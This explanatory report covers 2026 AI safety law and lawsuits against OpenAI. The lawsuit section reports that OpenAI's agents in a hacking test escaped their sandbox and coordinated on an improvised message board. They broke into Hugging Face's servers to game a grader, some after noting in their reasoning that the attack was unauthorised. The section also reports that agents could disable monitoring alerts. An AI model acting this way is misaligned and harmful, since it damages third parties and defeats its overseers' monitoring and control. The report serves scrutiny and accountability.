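1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
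2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack hurt nobody physically, and there is no sign that it caused a billion dollars in damage, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the fourth kind, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and KQED says nobody had told the models "to leave the building". A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show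 that the models had deceived OpenAI and not merely exploited a flaw in its systems.

The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can test or use a model internally for months before it must publish a transparency report. Developers send California summaries of internal risks, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are incident reports. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

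SB 53 requires a framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The attorney general could therefore penalise a company that promised strong controls on testing and did not apply them, but only if the promise was specific. OpenAI's May framework gives little detail on which models it covers before release. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished.

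### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027.

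Illinois has followed with SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the three states' laws as a move toward "a common baseline." OpenAI has also proposed writing these laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Matching state laws reduce paperwork for companies, but they also mean that a weakness in California's approach, such as letting a company choose its own promises, can recur elsewhere.

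The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The act would therefore still cover a Claude model that fell just below SB 53's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but those that do not sign it must still meet the act's requirements in some other way.

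Under the code, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each covered model and keep it up to date. In its May framework, OpenAI promises to update the report for a model under EU law if it has reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. It also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. California, by contrast, requires no update after release unless the developer substantially modifies the model. The code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if no one is injured. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

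### Recommendations from the Carnegie Endowment

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's basic approach. It argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set detailed safety rules now, but that waiting could leave the public exposed. A law like SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose evidence and gives the government a way to check it. Future laws can then draw on that evidence.

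They recommend that California:

- strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models and assess companies' safety claims;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could cause capabilities to increase very rapidly.

They also identify choices that will shape how the law works, including which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework must be. A framework that specified when each safeguard applied would have left less room for competing interpretations in February. But more detail would also give companies more commitments they could violate, and OpenAI has already responded to legal liability by making its statutory framework less specific. Unless California sets minimum content for frameworks, better evaluators will mostly be checking whether companies have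 kept commitments they chose themselves.

Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

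## OpenAI's restructuring agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it cannot change on its own, unlike the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. It made them because it wanted to reorganise a business that a charity controlled, and both officials could have challenged the plan in court. The agreements turned a very broad statement of purpose into about 20 duties. Some include a date or a number, while others depend on what directors were thinking or on documents the public cannot see.

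### From the founding mission to the memorandum

Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all state that they exist to benefit humanity. OpenAI's statement has had unusual legal weight because the company began as a charity, incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

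In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and investors' profits were capped. The nonprofit's own activities then shrank. WTOP reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education. Under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

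Critics were still petitioning California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. On 15 May OpenAI (2025) wrote to him that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It did not answer every argument in detail, and noted that some were already part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders.

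The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, compares the final deal with what came before.

| Subject | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
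| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but still worse than the old structure. It also worried that the right to extra shares would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution when it reviews a model.

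### What OpenAI agreed with California

California Attorney General Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. In return for OpenAI's commitments, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material.

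Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco under paragraph 24. The memorandum sets no fines, so Bonta would probably have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply.

The most important promise, in paragraph 8, is that the new company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Anyone can check that the charter contains this rule, but it is much harder to check whether directors follow it, because a board could approve a release for commercial reasons and record different ones. The paragraph doesn't define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit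 and the mission can also conflict.

Under paragraphs 9 and 11, the committee oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment", and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The scope of the approval right is uncertain. It follows the committee's practice before the restructuring and a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had still not published a year after the deal. The attorney general receives a copy of the new contract, but the public does not. The wording is also clearer about releases than about earlier stages. To stop a training run or an internal test, the committee would have to treat the halt as a safety measure or rely on its approval right.

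Other duties are easier to check, at least in part:

- Under paragraph 14, at least one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair must, within a year, serve only on the nonprofit's board. This is the most measurable promise, with both a number and a deadline.
- Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. Readers can see whether a report exists, but the memorandum does not specify what it must contain.
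- Under paragraph 18, members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. Only the participants know whether the meetings happen.
- Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.

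The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto a change. The period matters because paragraph 2 leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up the special shares that give it control. If the attorney general hires experts to review a proposed change, OpenAI must pay their reasonable costs. A notice that omits required information doesn't count as notice.

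Some paragraphs would be difficult to enforce. In paragraph 12, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which it could arguably satisfy with modest measures. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgement.

### What Delaware secured

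Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser. Her Statement of No Objection has most of the same conditions as California's memorandum, including the committee's power to halt releases, advance notice of major governance changes, and the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety issues. Delaware can therefore act if California does not, and Jennings told the Financial Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

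Both states also obtained a commitment on the OpenAI Charter, the company's earlier statement of principles. California requires the company to publish it. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary describes a stronger commitment, to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. One of those principles is a promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if it shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

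According to Not For Private Gain, a Delaware official called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition pointed out that the promise to assist a competitor is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company in the way the safety rule does. OpenAI has said little about how it would recognise a competitor's project that qualified for help, or what that help would involve.

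### The September 2026 review

Ten months after the deal, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the memorandum's paragraphs. The reviewers were critics of the company, and one, Encode's Nathan Calvin, had also fought with it over SB 53. Their ratings were still fairly generous, because they often presumed compliance when the facts were private and they had no sign of a breach.

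| Rating | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Compliant | California headquarters (1); nonprofit control (2); same mission (3); Charter published (4); committee can halt releases (11) |
| Presumed compliant | Nonprofit directors' duties (5); charitable assets (6); nonprofit's approval of major changes (7); committee's approval right (9); chair's independence and access (10); meetings (18); notice (19); training for directors on both boards (21) |
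| Partially compliant | Reducing risks to teenagers and others (12) |
| Potentially noncompliant | Only the mission counts on safety (8); staff and resources for the nonprofit (13); majority of independent directors (15) |
| Uncertain | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees (16) |
| To be determined | Second nonprofit-only director (14); annual report (17) |

The eight presumed ratings are weak evidence that OpenAI complied. For several of the duties they cover, only OpenAI and the attorneys general have the relevant documents.

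There is better evidence for the committee's power to halt releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

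His testimony partly answers a complaint by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen. When the deal was announced, Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Two formal delays are some evidence that it has. But the review found no public details of when they happened, how long they lasted or why the committee wanted them. They may have come before the restructuring, and the company's lack of objection could mean that it respects the committee or that the delays hardly affected it.

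The rating on paragraph 8 is harder to justify. Several safety incidents, above all the Hugging Face attack, made the coalition doubt that OpenAI was putting the mission first. But a serious failure does not show that directors gave weight to profit, since they may have misjudged the risk or never heard about it. The coalition did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation into the attack.

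On paragraph 13, the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to run its grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about staff for safety research, so his answer was reasonable in that context, but it fits poorly with an agreement that makes a nonprofit committee the final check on the company's safety decisions.

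A lack of staff would not necessarily break the agreement. Paragraph 13 requires the company to provide, free of charge, whatever the nonprofit reasonably requests to support its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. So if the committee has too little help, it is probably because the nonprofit never asked for more, and the attorney general would have to argue that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties.

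Nearly all of those directors also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. The coalition counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The website *OpenAI Report Card*, which is also critical of OpenAI, accuses the company of self-dealing. It cites evidence from the Musk case that Sam Altman held more than $2 billion in stakes across about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These stakes do not prove that any contract was bad for OpenAI. Under paragraph 15, the company's board judges whether its own members are independent.

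*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the statement when OpenAI restructured, and the Report Card's rating of the mission treats this as a retreat. The coalition found no public change since then. Both can be right because paragraph 3 preserves the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time of the deal and does not restore wording from earlier mission statements.

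### The second director and the annual report

OpenAI met the deadline in paragraph 14 soon after the coalition's review. On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He became only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which left two nonprofit-only directors out of 11.

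California's wording refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware requires two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met this requirement.

Christiano is more independent than the minimum required. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee he joined does not yet meet that standard, because outsiders cannot see most of what it decides.

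The annual report was still missing at the September review, and none appears to have followed by early December. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so a natural reading is that the first report was due around the anniversary. But the memorandum gives no exact date, and OpenAI could argue that "annually" means by calendar or financial year.

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, according to OpenAI. These figures don't satisfy paragraph 17, which requires the company itself to report on the mission. The memorandum sets no minimum for the foundation's spending.

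Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce the agreements. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises as a private citizen. He had donated about $38 million to the nonprofit and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court. His main claims at trial were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which here meant that the defendants had allegedly diverted charitable gifts to private ends. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of helping them. OpenAI denied promising to stay purely nonprofit and said Musk was trying to hold back a competitor to his own company, xAI.

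The case produced unusually direct evidence of the founders' intentions. In private notes from 2017, Brockman wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then became a benefit corporation three months later, it would have been a lie. The notes show that one founder saw a possible conflict between what they might say and do, but not that they had already decided to make the change. OpenAI argued that Musk had taken the notes out of context.

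Emails from 2017 also weakened Musk's position by showing that he had discussed a for-profit structure himself and wanted majority ownership and control of it. The emails make it hard to argue that the founders all understood OpenAI's nonprofit form as permanent, though Musk could still object to a version that enriched others.

In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations ran out, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. The limitations period starts when a plaintiff knows, or should know, of the harm. OpenAI had openly created its for-profit arm in 2019, more than five years before Musk filed the federal case. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal.

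The attorneys general would start from a stronger position than Musk did because they have signed terms and would not need to reconstruct what the founders told one another in 2015. When a duty has a deadline, it is also obvious when a breach occurs. By contrast, OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, so a donor could easily wait too long to object. But Bonta and Jennings can choose not to sue, and a member of the public who believes OpenAI has broken the memorandum can probably do little more than ask them to act.

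## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing safeguards

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company misled the public about the safeguards around its tests of models' hacking ability. That July, during one such internal test, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which released a detailed account of the attack in August.

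### What OpenAI said about its tests

According to the introduction of the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used test environments secure enough to contain them.

OpenAI's own descriptions are more precise. They come from a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a technical report that OpenAI released with it on 26 August:

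- OpenAI tests hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated environment "separate from OpenAI's internal infrastructure and the public internet".
- In most training and tests, its agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) are "meant to remain isolated from one another".
- Before the attack, OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox.
- It also had reasoning monitors, AI systems that read the working a model writes out and look for misbehaviour. They covered many training runs for its most advanced models and most of its staff's use of coding agents.

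OpenAI wrote these descriptions after the attack, so they can't have misled anyone before it, but they show what OpenAI intended the safeguards to do. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card was more cautious than the assurances in the complaint, because it described reviewing the model's actions only afterwards rather than overseeing them constantly.

### The warnings from May to July 2026

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

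| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, and the service became an improvised message board |
| 26 May | Agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. Around this time an internal team noticed both the message board activity and the forbidden access |
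| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the shared service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and began blocking the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
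| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

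The internal team's observation in late May apparently did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. OpenAI says they were unaware of the message board and did not understand its significance. But responders had connected the 27 June alert to the message board a week earlier, so some security staff already knew about it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the agents also got into an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account on another service.

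METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

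Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and they cooperated to find a way to cheat. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the test would be scored, because they believed the scorer would check whether they had solved the tasks properly. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but went ahead anyway. Others refused to take part.

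The state and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company learned from its own alert on 19 July, then found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening and for about six days afterwards.

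### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI's most damaging admission is that its reasoning monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it used by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July system might have done worse, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the attack.

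OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, because testers can't measure how well a model can hack while filters are blocking it from hacking. That reason doesn't apply to a reasoning monitor, which can run without restricting the model. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on staff who used its models for coding, so it was monitoring those coding agents more closely than the agents it had asked to hack.

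In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which comes close to admitting neglect. In the technical report, it wrote that they "could have", which only acknowledges a missed opportunity.

### The letter from 15 attorneys general

Before California sued, the attorneys general of Iowa, Alabama, Texas, Florida and 11 other states wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August 2026, warning that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. All 15 are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI faced pressure from both parties.

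In their letter, the Iowa Attorney General and the other attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve 11 categories of records, including everything on earlier intrusions by its models and on staff requests for more safeguards. They also demanded that it protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and asked it to stop all internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control.

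The letter did not legally require OpenAI to stop testing. Its demand to keep records has more force, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, but the attorneys general were asking for a much broader halt. A long halt would have risks too, because developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it.

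Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena the same month. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026) broadly defines the conduct it covers, including intrusion into any network, credential, account or online service. Pennsylvania lawmakers had strengthened their attorney general's powers over harmful AI earlier in the year, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

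### What California alleges

Bonta announced his investigation in September and filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court two months later, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, possibly because the nonprofit's safety committee oversees model development.

The complaint portrays the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

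The complaint also alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count alone doesn't show how serious these incidents were, since a loss of control could range from a brief, harmless visit to a forbidden website to a serious break-in. Some of the incidents in the complaint sound serious, including intrusions into foreign government databases holding health information and an attack that gave agents administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

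Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, running the monitors during every test would not be enough.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. It did disclose that there were more than 80 incidents, but an investigator could not judge how serious they were from a total without dates or descriptions. Now that Bonta has sued, he can ask for the records through discovery,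 the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other.

The state's second claim is public nuisance, which officials traditionally use against dangers to a whole community, such as pollution. This claim does not require a false statement, so the state could lose on deception and still win an order against unsafe testing. OpenAI can argue that the attack harmed a few companies rather than the whole community, and that it has since dealt with the danger. The company now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

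Bonta can answer that OpenAI adopted these measures voluntarily and could drop them unless a court ordered it to keep them. The October disclosure also suggests that the danger had not ended.

### Proving deception without SB 53

To win under the fraudulent branch of the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. The outcome will therefore depend on each statement's exact wording, its audience, and when OpenAI made it.

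If OpenAI claimed "constant oversight" in those or similar words, that claim would be the easiest to disprove, because its reasoning monitors were not running. OpenAI could reply that other security tools were running and that one of them raised the alert on 27 June. "Robust" monitoring is vaguer and closer to ordinary sales talk. "Isolated" could mean either that OpenAI designed the sandbox to be isolated or that a model could not get out of it, and most readers would probably assume the second.

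The timing matters because a statement can become untrue. In March, OpenAI might have accurately described its sandboxes as isolated, as far as anyone knew. By June its agents had reached the internet, so the same description would have been wrong even if its writer didn't know.

OpenAI may also object that people choose ChatGPT for its answers, not for how the company tests unreleased models. That is probably true of most individual users, but business customers are more likely to care about testing, because they connect OpenAI's products to their own systems and want to know how well the company controls those products.

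SB 53 would have been harder to use than the Unfair Competition Law. It doesn't provide for court orders to change a company's practices, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI could argue that its staff honestly believed the sandbox worked. The Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent exemption, and its "unfair" branch might cover the testing itself even if every public statement was accurate.

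The disadvantage is the smaller penalty for each violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Counting misleading communications could produce a much larger sum. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing, at $1,250 per violation.

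Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost through its practices and give up any profits it made from those practices. Those amounts would be difficult to calculate because the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited OpenAI's technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards as evidence of the company's openness since the attack.

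The comparison with other laboratories helps OpenAI more against claims of carelessness than against claims that it made inaccurate statements. If no developer knows how to contain such models reliably, it is harder to call OpenAI unusually careless. But an inaccurate statement about OpenAI's tests would still be inaccurate even if other developers had the same problem. The comparison could even help the state, because a company that knew the whole industry had trouble controlling its agents had more reason to be careful about calling its own tests secure.

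OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing dates, internal decisions and excerpts from its models' reasoning, including material that Bonta can now use against it. Other companies may see the lawsuit as a reason to publish less after an accident. That is a drawback of bringing the case, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate.

The independent report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it covers little of what OpenAI's staff did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR says the official period was slightly longer, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The May warnings and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the scope of METR's review, and METR did not check the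 claims in OpenAI's report.

METR's independence also had limits. Its two researchers and their colleague from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR stated that the report noted every removal important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it made some editorial decisions out of concern that it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stood by its findings.

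### Intent, neglect or accident

In a statement that Lecher quotes, Bonta says OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight". This accuses the company of knowing about the danger and about the missing safeguards, but nobody claims that it wanted its models to attack Hugging Face. It is easy to prove that OpenAI knew about the danger, because it ran the test to measure a dangerous ability, but much harder to prove that it knew safeguards were missing.

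Bonta's descriptions vary on this point. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. In a newsletter on 22 November, he wrote that it "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The newsletter's wording implies that somebody saw the signs, while the complaint leaves open the possibility that OpenAI missed them by accident.

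The escape could reasonably be seen as an accident. The agents exploited previously unreported software flaws, and OpenAI attributes their behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The decision on 27 June is also easier to understand because suspicious network activity looks less alarming during a test that asks agents to hack.

OpenAI's decision to restart testing on 7 July is harder to excuse. Two days earlier, responders had found that someone had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI staff had already traced suspicious activity there to a hacking test. The company blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing without reasoning monitors, although it had good reason to expect that its models could find others. On the public evidence, neglect best explains that decision.

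The distinction could affect the size of any penalty, since California courts consider wilfulness when they set one. Several kinds of internal record would help to settle it:

- Messages between the on-call staff on 27 June would show what they knew. Continuing the test would look reckless if they knew that agents had reached the internet, but more like an honest misjudgement if they had seen only odd traffic inside OpenAI's network.
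- Records of the restart would show who approved it, whether anyone objected, and whether cost or a deadline influenced the decision.
- Planning documents could reveal why the monitors did not cover hacking tests. The 15 attorneys general cited press reports that in some earlier tests "monitoring systems had been disconnected". Disconnecting a monitor suggests a deliberate choice, while never extending it to a new kind of test could be an oversight.
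- The dates of the 80-plus losses of control matter because only those that OpenAI knew about before July could have warned it.
- Drafts of OpenAI's public statements would show whether the people who approved them knew about the escapes. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, two days after agents first gained unintended internet access. If anyone who approved a claim about secure testing had already heard from the team that noticed the access, the state would have evidence of an intent to mislead.

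## Chatbot safety claims and lawsuits over harm to users

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT. Florida was the first state to sue the company, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). Its suit concerns a product that millions of Floridians use, while California's later suit concerns OpenAI's internal tests.

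Families had already sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. The companies argued that the user had broken the rules, or that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

### OpenAI's statements and Florida's evidence

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of a page about ChatGPT's parental controls that reads "Built with safety in mind", according to Orlando Weekly. The state's first words are "Not so." The complaint also quotes several other claims and contrasts them with OpenAI's decisions.

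| What OpenAI said | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Parental controls work only if a family links its accounts, and parents get alerts only in "limited situations" |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version has no age check, and the paid version asks for an age without verifying it |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety testing so that it could launch a day before a Google model |
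| ChatGPT is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gives false information, and its advertisements did not disclose this |

Florida also objects to design choices that it says keep people talking to ChatGPT. Its memory of past conversations is on by default, and it speaks in the first person, flatters users and suggests ways to continue.

Florida's fraud count centres on the claim about teenagers, which comes from a LinkedIn post. The state treats it as a promise that ChatGPT is safe for them, but "helps keep" is a weaker claim. The words "by default" are easier to test because they suggest that parents don't have to do anything. OpenAI can apply special protections for teenagers only if it knows or suspects a user's age. In January 2026 it began estimating ages from how people use their accounts. The complaint does not mention this system, which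 can misjudge a user's age and falls short of the verification Florida wants.

The timing of OpenAI's statements is also a problem for the state's case. The complaint does not give publication dates for the LinkedIn post or the parental controls page. According to the complaint, the controls began in September 2025, months after some of the deaths it describes, so the users who died before then cannot have relied on a page about them.

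The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and lists Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, among the model's users. OpenAI made that admission on 29 April 2025, about an update it had released a few days earlier and then withdrawn. Adam died on 11 April, before the update was released. He may have encountered the same fault in an earlier version, but the admission doesn't prove that he did.

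OpenAI was first accused in 2024 of rushing GPT-4o's testing. Florida also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, but does not cite an internal document.

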